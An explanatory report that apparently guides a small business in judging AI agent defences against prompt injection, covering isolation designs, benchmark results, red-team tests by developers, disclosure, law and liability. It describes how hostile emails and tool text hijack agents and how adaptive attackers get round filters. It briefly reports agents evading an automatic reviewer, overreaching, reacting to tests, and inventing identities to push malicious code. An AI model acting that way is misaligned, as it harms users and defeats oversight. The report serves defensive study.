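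As a compromise, the planning model can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the agent to act on it, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers direct flows of data, but not what an outsider could infer from watching which tools the agent uses.

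### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without tracking where the data came from. Each rule names a tool and the values it may receive, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. After the agent reads it, a language model proposes new rules that also let the agent read recent mail and post a summary to Slack. An attacker may have manipulated that model, so a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules permit anything the old ones did not. Stricter rules take effect at once, and looser ones need a person's approval. Only 6% of updates in the tests were looser, so few would need approval.

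Progent's rules cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In that test, the software approved every looser rule automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. However, a version of Progent that sits between the agent and its external tools can't check tools built into the agent.

### Six design patterns

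Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build a more limited agent. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned call |
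| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document sorted wrongly |
| Dual LLM | The model that reads outside text has no tools | Corrupt the text that passes through |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading anything | Change the content of a planned call |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query | Influence the query |

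The patterns near the top of the table are simple to build but suit few jobs. An action selector could send customers the workshop's opening hours, but it couldn't summarise the inbox.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They reported that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against an agent with FIDES and its policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them by hand. They made such exclusions when a check had blocked the action, when the policy permitted it, or when the attack had changed only some text, though a customer might still object to the last two.

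Across the four task types, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. With the same policy checks, an ordinary agent completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. With a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points. Better models may therefore reduce the number of tasks lost to these protections, but in this test the loss was large.

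Du and colleagues compared several systems on four benchmarks. Each cell of the next table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 7.1% / 80.9% | 0.0% / 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.0% / 80.0% |
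| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 6.7% | 1.4% / 63.3% |
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 31.1% / 77.1% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

CaMeL's 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDyn is weak evidence of security, because the agent completed none of the benchmark's tasks. Those tasks require the agent to adapt to what it finds, but CaMeL fixes its plan in advance. On DTap, where an automated attacker wrote the attacks, all three systems let many through.

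RATION has the best overall results, but its designers ran the comparison. It also learned its normal ranges from other tasks in the same benchmarks, and a firm that has just bought an assistant has no past tasks to learn them from.

Isolation doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a separate worker agent, which can return only values in a format agreed beforehand. The raw text never enters the main agent's context, so an injected instruction can't stay there and influence every later step. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of its tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence.

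Benchmarks can also understate how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not handle tasks in which the agent's next step legitimately depends on outside text. They built a benchmark of such tasks and tested Progent on it. Progent stopped almost every attack that tried to switch the agent to another tool, but it did little against attacks that changed a detail of a permitted call, such as an account number. The agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks.

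### A benchmark that found no benefit

This kind of defence did much worse on a new benchmark in October 2026. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work only through shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It adapted CaMeL and Progent to this setting and ran five models on 200 combinations of task and attack. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent adaptation |
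|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Nine of the ten changes could be due to chance, and the tenth, for Sonnet with Progent, was an increase. The Progent adaptation also cut GPT-4o-mini's completed tasks from 54% to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell-level versions of CaMeL and Progent.

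That limit matters because the CaMeL-style version left out most of CaMeL. It had no quarantined model and no program written in advance. The agent still read hostile text and decided what to do next, while a filter checked its commands against a policy based on the user's request. This tests only the third step in the delivery example.

Shell commands are also harder to check than tool calls. A tool for sending mail has a separate recipient field that a rule can check against a list. A shell command is free text that can start another program, and a rule loose enough to allow the agent's real work may also allow an attack. For example, one of the benchmark's attacks changes a version number in a project file that an agent may have good reason to edit anyway.

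The studies also count success differently. A language model judged the INFUSE runs and marked a run as compromised if the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The human annotators who checked the judge were explicitly told to count unsuccessful attempts, so a filter could block every harmful command without changing the score. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that a check had blocked as successful.

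This difference could explain a good deal. Across the benchmark, the judge marked 8,573 runs as compromised, and a program that looked for concrete traces of the attack found none in 39% of them. The difference probably doesn't explain everything, since the other 61% did leave traces.

Reconciling the findings would require running the full CaMeL and the original Progent on INFUSE's tasks and counting attempted and completed harm separately. If the full systems block the harm while the model keeps attempting it, both sets of results are right. If the harm still occurs, the earlier benchmarks were too easy. For now, INFUSE is a good reason to ask any supplier of a "CaMeL-style" product whether the model that chooses the actions also reads outside text.

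### What the furniture maker can rule out

The next table applies the reviewer's question to the firm's assistant, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads outside text.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without a network for spreadsheet programs | A program deletes or uploads other files | The total is wrong |
| Connections only to the mail, file and bank services | Uploads to an attacker's website | A leak by email |
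| At most €5,000 in payments and 30 emails a day | Larger losses | Bad payments and emails within those limits |
| Labels for who may read each file | Sending the discount list to a customer | A leak of a file with the wrong label |
| A plan fixed before the assistant reads mail | Extra recipients and unplanned payments | Wrong amounts or wording in planned actions |

None of these limits checks whether the content of an allowed action is true. When the manager asks for a reply to a customer's enquiry, the plan is to read the enquiry, look up the price and draft the reply. A hostile enquiry can't change those steps, but it might make the quarantined model write €200 where the price list has €2,000. The software could copy the price directly from the list, which would protect the number but not the rest of the reply.

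The limits also fail to protect data if the policy behind them is wrong. If someone marks the whole shared folder as readable by customers because it contains the price list, the software will follow that rule and let the assistant send out the discount list in the same folder too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about Progent, whose guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, which people easily get wrong. It adds that hostile text may cause an automatic update to loosen the rules by mistake. The furniture maker should therefore try a few forbidden actions, such as sending the discount list to a test address, and check that the software refuses them.

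The hardest tasks are those that legitimately require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's steps should rarely depend on untrusted text, and the AgentDojo benchmark partly supports this view. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depended on what the agent found, but 44% of its banking tasks did. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

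The furniture maker might ask its assistant to do whatever a trade fair's checklist for exhibitors requires. The checklist could legitimately include emailing a drawing of the firm's stand and paying a fee, and nobody can plan those steps before reading it. A quarantined model could match each item to a short list of jobs the firm allows, such as "send the stand drawing to the organiser" or "prepare the fee for approval", and leave any unmatched items to the manager. A forged checklist could still trigger one of those jobs at the wrong time, but it couldn't add a new one.

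## Judging a developer's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even a product with good limits leaves some risk. Its developer has to decide whether that risk is low enough to start selling it, and the customer has to decide whether to believe the developer. Suppose the furniture maker is considering replacing its assistant with a dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and it often hands parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI tells customers in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that it helps protect their information and "keep important decisions in your hands".

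No test could disprove this statement, because it doesn't specify which decisions are important or how often the protection may fail. A reviewer has to restate it as a claim that a test could disprove.

### The parts of a claim that someone can check

The table uses OpenAI's automated email tests of dots as an example. They come from the appendix on dots in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Part of the claim | What the reviewer needs to know | The answer for dots |
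|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The model, harness, settings and date | Dots running Astra with their own confirmation policy, September 2026 |
| Attacker | What the attacker controls and knows, and how many tries they get | Someone who can email the dot and knows its policy and tools |
| Harms | Which outcomes count as a failure | Unauthorised actions, such as disclosing private data, forwarding mail or diverting a payment |
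| Evidence | Who ran the test, how often, and who won | OpenAI's automated attacker, with no successes |
| What remains | Known weaknesses and untested situations | Vulnerabilities that OpenAI describes only in general terms |
| Who bears the loss | Who pays if the safeguards fail | A matter for the contract, since the appendix doesn't cover it |

The claim then becomes roughly that, in OpenAI's September tests, no email from its automated attacker made a dot running Astra take an unauthorised action. This claim is much narrower than the launch statement, but a single successful attack in a repeat of the test would contradict it.

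The list of harms needs particular care because a dot can contribute to harm without taking any unauthorised action. For example, if a hostile email causes a dot to tell the office manager that a false invoice is genuine, the manager may pay it.

The date matters because developers revise their documents. OpenAI changed the Astra card three times in September. One change replaced several tests with slightly updated versions, including one that measures how often a model tries to get around a block by Codex's automatic reviewer. On that test, the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5% to 7.3%, so a supplier could honestly quote either figure.

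### How OpenAI attacked its dots

OpenAI ran two automated tests with an internal version of GPT-Red, its attacking model. In the bulk test, each dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written under realistic sender names. GPT-Red had access to the dot's task, confirmation policy and tool descriptions. No attack succeeded in 100 runs. In the runs that staff inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

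In the other test, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time. After each failure, it saw the dot's response and which tools the dot had called, then rewrote the email and tried again. Each try went to a fresh copy of the dot that had not seen the earlier attacks. Across 100 of these chains of rewrites, GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts, and none succeeded.

These are good results, given that the attacker had inside information, could learn from its failures and had about 26 tries per chain. A stranger who sends the furniture maker's dot an attack copied from the internet would very probably fail.

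But the 2,638 attempts are not independent, because the attempts in a chain are versions of one email and tend to fail for the same reason. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.1% per attempt. Counting chains instead gives an upper limit of 3% for the share of chains that would succeed, the same as for runs of the bulk test. A chain that fails 26 times is still stronger evidence than one failed email, but weaker than 26 independent failures.

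Even the 3% figure holds only if real attackers resemble GPT-Red. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so Astra was already prepared for this kind of attacker. Attacks from human competitors in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded more often against Astra, 8.5% of the time within 15 tries. That benchmark used different tasks and didn't test dots, so it can't predict how often dots would fail, but it is a good reason not to rely on one attacker's lack of success.

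The simulated inbox was also unusual because a third of the mail was hostile. A dot that has just flagged dozens of suspicious emails may be more likely to flag the next one than a dot that sees a single attack among thousands of ordinary messages. Starting afresh for each attempt avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover an attacker who uses the time an always-on agent allows to send friendly, harmless emails for three weeks before asking for anything.

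OpenAI also ran smaller tests. In one, it gave dots 151 tasks with misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and it observed no misaligned behaviour. In a harder version of its workplace tests, which check for overreach, dots had a severe failure in 0.84% of cases.

The launch statement also advertises a separate check before dots act. The check is a version of Auto-review, which OpenAI tested on records of its employees' dots that it had edited so that an action was no longer allowed. The test included 30 examples in each of six categories, including data disclosure and financial commitments. The reviewer generally did well, but it did slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is when the furniture maker would most want a second opinion.

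### What the human testers found

People from inside and outside OpenAI then tried to hijack dots in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. They posed as colleagues, marketplace websites and other automated agents across email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. Some user requests were deliberately broad.

The dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and they generally did not send data to outside domains. Several testers tried to get a dot to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address or to add outsiders to internal meetings, and all their attempts failed.

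However, the testers found weaknesses in disclosure and confirmation that led OpenAI to revise its confirmation policy. OpenAI then retested selected scenarios and reported that results in those scenarios had improved.

That retest shows that the new policy helps with problems OpenAI already knew about. It provides much less evidence about variations on those problems, because the people who wrote the policy knew what had gone wrong. Hossen found that a similar instruction worked much better on some pages than on others, so the policy may also work less well on variations. A better test would give the revised dots to new testers who had not seen the old scenarios.

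A reader can't tell from the appendix how many people took part in the human tests, how long they worked, how many attacks succeeded or how much harm those attacks would have done. Three minor leaks in a month of testing and 30 serious ones in an afternoon would both fit OpenAI's description.

### Whether the verdict follows

OpenAI acknowledges that it is still fixing known vulnerabilities but considers deployment "appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks typically needed significant preparation and were often hard to reproduce. They also needed either a very permissive instruction from the user or advanced techniques across several services.

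The need for preparation should keep out casual attackers. It matters less if an attacker can prepare once and use the result against thousands of dots, or if one victim is worth a day's work. The furniture maker might be worth that much work, because its current assistant can pay out €5,000 a day.

Permissive instructions are probably not rare among dots' customers. OpenAI markets dots as agents "built to handle everything", and a dot that needs exact instructions for each job isn't much use overnight. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advised users of its browser agent to give specific instructions and avoid combining broad access with vague directions. The advice is sensible, but dots are supposed to make that way of working unnecessary. To judge how much protection this condition offers, a reviewer would need to know how many users give permissive instructions. Users who give specific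 instructions are still exposed to attacks that use advanced techniques.

An attack that is hard to reproduce may still be useful to an attacker. If it works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it three times will probably see it fail every time. An attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

OpenAI was not necessarily wrong to launch. No agent on sale is free of this risk, the automated tests were demanding, and OpenAI disclosed that known vulnerabilities remain, which a supplier could easily have left out. The evidence supports using dots for work in which a mistake would be embarrassing or mildly expensive. It supports giving one a bank account much less strongly, because OpenAI made its decision for its users as a whole, while the furniture maker has to consider its own possible loss.

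The appendix contains a second verdict that is easy to confuse with this one. OpenAI's leadership determined, based partly on an internal report, that the safeguards were "sufficient for dots' public launch". The report's public summary covers monitoring for misaligned behaviour and for misuse in biology and hacking, but doesn't describe any protection against a stranger who hijacks a customer's dot.

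### A headline about browser agents

A claim can also lose its conditions when other people repeat it. The Decoder's headline said that Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, but the article explained that the zero success rate applied only with auto mode on.

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of Anthropic's 129 scenarios and on 3.70% of attempts. Attacks on Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in nine scenarios and on 0.93% of attempts, so Opus 5 wasn't the most resistant model in the test that supposedly showed it had solved the problem.

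Anthropic also left out a configuration that customers use. Cowork always runs prompt injection probes, while auto mode is optional, but the browser test covered Cowork only with both safeguards or with neither. Customers who left auto mode off had no figure for their setup, though the true rate was probably between the two published ones.

Earlier Anthropic cards included a live contest in which outsiders attacked the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the Opus 5 contest when it published that model's card, so it made the card's headline claim without that evidence.

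### What the four large developers disclose

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. Some of its comparison is now out of date.

| Developer | VentureBeat's findings | Figures published since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rates for four surfaces, with and without safeguards, and a live contest | Similar breakdowns in July and September, the latter with a stronger attacker and fallback models |
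| OpenAI | One score, for known attacks through connectors | Direct and indirect attacks by GPT-Red, Gray Swan's benchmark, and tests of dots |
| Google | No rate in the documents for Gemini 3 | 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash within 15 tries, in Anthropic's September card |
| Meta | A rate for its protective software, but not for a model in a product | 16.5% for its Muse Spark model within 15 tries, in Anthropic's July card |

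OpenAI has changed the most. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an update of 3 August that added results for the three versions of GPT-5.6. The Astra card, released a month later, included results from an outside tester.

OpenAI has also retired the connector test that VentureBeat discussed, saying that recent models score too high for it to be informative. That is a fair reason, but retiring the test interrupts a useful series of scores. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, which means it failed about 18 times as often (3.7% versus 0.2%).

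The new figures also show why one developer's own test isn't enough for choosing a model. Both tests in the next table used indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6.

| Version | GPT-Red's attacks, average success rate | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order is exactly reversed. A buyer who read only OpenAI's August figures would have chosen Luna as the safest version, while one who read only Anthropic's July card would have avoided it. Tests can also differ when developers use the same outside tester. OpenAI later reported 27.0% for Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, which had grown from 1,130 attacks in July to 1,810.

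VentureBeat's finding about Google concerned the documents released with a model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Google researchers, reports attack success rates, but for versions of Gemini that Google has since replaced. The newer rates for Gemini and Muse Spark come from a competitor's system card, so a buyer should ask Google and Meta for their own. Meta's published rate applies only to products that use LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

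Most of these disclosures are about models rather than the products customers buy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, looked at what the developers of 30 agent products had made public. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. The index stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include the dots appendix. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but a customer can't use those results.

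### Why developers hold back detail

OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report because they might help attackers. Anthropic gives a longer list of reasons in its July card, which reproduces the instructions it gave another of its models for reviewing a draft of the alignment section. Anthropic did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model or publish findings it could not substantiate. The reviewing model pointed out two shortfalls, and Anthropic revised the text.

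The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strong for an unfixed vulnerability. If OpenAI described a working attack on dots, its customers would be in danger until the company fixed the problem. The argument is much weaker for the number of testers, the hours they spent or the share of their attacks that worked, because customers learn a lot from these figures and attackers learn very little.

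*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises a similar gap in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. cheema argues that the company disclosed these results incompletely and gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is about alignment tests, but readers of the dots appendix similarly know that a problem exists without knowing how large it is.

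Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. OpenAI followed this principle when it explained how ChatGPT checks web addresses before an agent opens them. Publishing that design did little harm because the check doesn't depend on secrecy. However, an attacker who knows the wording of a confirmation policy can look for cases it doesn't cover. The zero success rate for dots is therefore stronger evidence because GPT-Red had the policy.

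Developers can publish a detailed argument without publishing attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, one of which is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, and lists the case's limitations. A reader can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole report. This format also makes the verdict easier to revise. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. A similar argument about prompt injection would be more useful to the furniture maker than another benchmark.

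### Flaws that developers fix quietly

When a company fixes a security flaw in ordinary software, it usually publishes an advisory, and many flaws get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that customers know what to update. The developer of a cloud agent may be tempted to say nothing, because it can fix a flaw for everyone overnight and customers have nothing to install. But customers may still need to look for damage from before the fix, such as a forwarding rule that an attacker created.

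In April 2026, The Register reported on security researcher Aonan Guan's attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The companies paid Guan for reporting the flaws but published no advisories and requested no CVE numbers. Users running an older version had no easy way to learn that they should update.

Companies can be more open than this. In June 2025, Microsoft published a CVE entry for EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract data from its Copilot assistant, even though it had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises OpenAI's disclosure of two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found them and built an attack that got past the agent's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed them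 within one business day.

Some flaws of this type have little to do with the model. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents. An attack success rate for the underlying model would probably not reveal such a weakness.

A sensible rule would be for developers to publish an advisory whenever an attack crosses a boundary that the product was supposed to enforce. Developers reasonably object to publishing one for every successful prompt injection, because attackers can reword an injection endlessly and thousands of near-identical notices would help nobody. The furniture maker can ask its supplier for a list of past advisories. If a supplier has sold an agent for two years and has none, its software may be excellent, but it more likely doesn't publish advisories.

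### Laws and standards

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a maximum attack success rate for an AI office assistant.

Stricter rules, including one on cybersecurity, cover high-risk uses such as choosing between job applicants. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring. A buyer needs to check which date now applies. The furniture maker's assistant is probably not high-risk when it handles invoices and enquiries, but it could become high-risk if the manager asks it to rank job applicants.

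The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, along with the remote processing they depend on. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also inform affected users. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and publish information about the flaws they fix, which should make undisclosed fixes less common.

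It is not yet clear how well this law fits agents. It fairly clearly covers a desktop program or browser extension, but it may not cover a service that customers use only through a website. It is also unclear whether a general weakness to prompt injection counts as a "known exploitable vulnerability". If it does, no current agent that reads strangers' text could easily comply. Regulators may instead accept a documented risk assessment with suitable limits.

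The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued voluntary guidance. Its 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes indirect prompt injection. The same year, the NIST centre that later became CAISI published an agent hijacking experiment in which new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. In early 2026, NIST asked for evidence on securing agents, started an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. None of these documents certifies a product. If a supplier claims that its agent "meets NIST standards", the furniture maker should ask which document the supplier means and who checked the agent against it.

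### Who pays when the safeguards fail

Terms of service usually leave most of the loss with the customer. In its safety advice for Cowork, Anthropic tells users they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including messages and purchases. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally limited each company's liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate, and consumers in Europe have rights that a contract cannot remove.

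Suppose the furniture maker pays its supplier €40 a month, or €480 a year. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the furniture maker could recover at most €480 after paying a false invoice for €2,000, and only if it could show that the supplier was at fault. The supplier's contract with the model developer probably has a similar limit. The bank may not refund the money either, because the payment was made with valid credentials.

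The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software. But it protects only individuals and excludes damage to property and data used exclusively for professional purposes, so it would not help the furniture maker recover the invoice amount.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI recommends limiting the browser agent's access to sensitive accounts where possible. In a dispute, a supplier whose documentation gives similar advice may argue that a customer who connected a bank account accepted the risk.

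The furniture maker can ask its supplier to cover losses from prompt injection up to the assistant's daily payment limit of €5,000. A small supplier might refuse because it can't afford the insurance, so a refusal doesn't prove that the product is unsafe. But if the supplier refuses, the furniture maker should treat the full €5,000 a day as its own money at risk, whatever the supplier says about the attack success rate.

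## Testing a deployment and deciding whether to approve it

If its supplier won't cover the losses, the furniture maker needs evidence about its own assistant. No published attack success rate takes account of the firm's permissions, its mailbox or the manager who approves payments. A test of a few days can, in this order:

1. Copy the real configuration and fill it with invented data.
2. Write down which outcomes count as failures.
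3. Run attacks from a published test suite, or pay testers to write new ones.
4. Run the firm's ordinary tasks as well.
5. Record which safeguard stopped each attack.
6. Decide which abilities to approve.
7. Test again when something changes.

Most of this takes little technical skill. If the firm can afford outside help with only one step, it should be the third.

### A copy with nothing real in it

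The test copy needs the same model, harness, connectors, permission rules and confirmation policy as the assistant the firm will use, because a change to any of them can change the test result. The mailbox, customer list and bank account should be fake. Including a few customers with unusual names makes a leaked record easy to recognise in an outgoing email.

The copy must also have no way to reach real people. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of hacking ability that the institute ran in July 2026 with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic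 and found no resulting harm. It now requires a reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. An office assistant is more likely to email a fake invoice to a real customer than to attack anyone, but cutting off the copy's access to real people prevents both.

### What counts as a failure

The reviewer should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards. For the furniture maker, failures might include money going to the wrong account, private data reaching the wrong person, an email sent without approval, a false note saved in memory, and a misleading summary that could cause any of these.

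Published tests sometimes define a successful attack too narrowly for a buyer's needs. On AgentDojo, an attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, notes that a transfer to an account other than the one the attacker specified doesn't count, even if the agent was trying to do what the attacker asked. The furniture maker would still lose the €2,000 in that case. A reviewer should therefore check what changed in the mailbox and the bank account after each run, regardless of the attacker's goal.

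An average can also hide the worst harms. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports an average success rate of 57% across five attacks. One only sent a harmless email to a stranger. Another emailed the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage than the email to a stranger. The furniture maker should count successful attacks separately for each harm on its list.

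### Published test suites

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary software checks the state of the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

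AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. In 2024, every model tested completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, in part because weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's lack of capability.

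The suite is still widely used, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages it for AISI's testing software. Its main weaknesses are a fixed set of attacks and predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the suite's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. (Costa and colleagues' figure of 44% for the banking tasks would mean about seven in banking alone, so the two teams must define this differently.) A defence that holds the agent to its first plan will look both safe and useful on tasks that don't require a change of plan.

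AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires replanning and includes an outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn's 560 cases, and almost all of them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, cut the share of completed tasks to nearly zero because they flagged helpful instructions as attacks. AgentDyn models the trade fair checklist better than AgentDojo does, but by default it uses one generic type of attack.

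*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker to both suites. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent remained effective against the adapted ones. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message said. The furniture maker should therefore test the agent with requests its staff actually type, including "deal with the post", and not only with precise ones written for the test.

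A model's vulnerability also depends on the route an attack takes. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical hostile text in either a tool's output or its description and tested 13 models on AgentDojo. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer on one route was more vulnerable on the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. For the median model, testing only outputs understated the higher rate by 1.4 percentage points, so the problem is severe in only a few models. A buyer has to test both routes to find out whether it has one of them.

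The reviewer can look for kinds of attack the firm has not considered in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft catalogue with an index of attacks on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

People often mistake a run of one of these suites on the supplier's model for a test of the product. The suites come with their own simulated tools, so the run leaves out the firm's connectors, its permission rules and the manager. For a similar reason, Nguyen and colleagues say that the attack success rates in INFUSE apply only to the harness they used. The furniture maker can still recreate a suite's tasks and attacker goals in its own copy.

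### Government tests

CAISI, which has since become CAISSI, worked with AISI on the 2025 experiment. Their testers developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others, which produced the rise from 11% to 81%. The attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The target was a Claude model from October 2024, so the method is now more useful than the numbers.

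CAISI has since built a private test called HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied it to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI first tried the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of attacker goal and route, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated attacker that tailored attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to take longer to hijack than the other downloadable models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

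Because HijackEval is private, developers can't train their models on it, but the furniture maker also can't run it or read its cases. The adaptive part covered only one attacker goal and one route. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added safeguards, while it tested the American models with the safeguards in their public versions. A supplier's product built on GLM-5.2 might be more secure than the assessment suggests if the supplier adds good filters, or less secure if it gives the model broad permissions.

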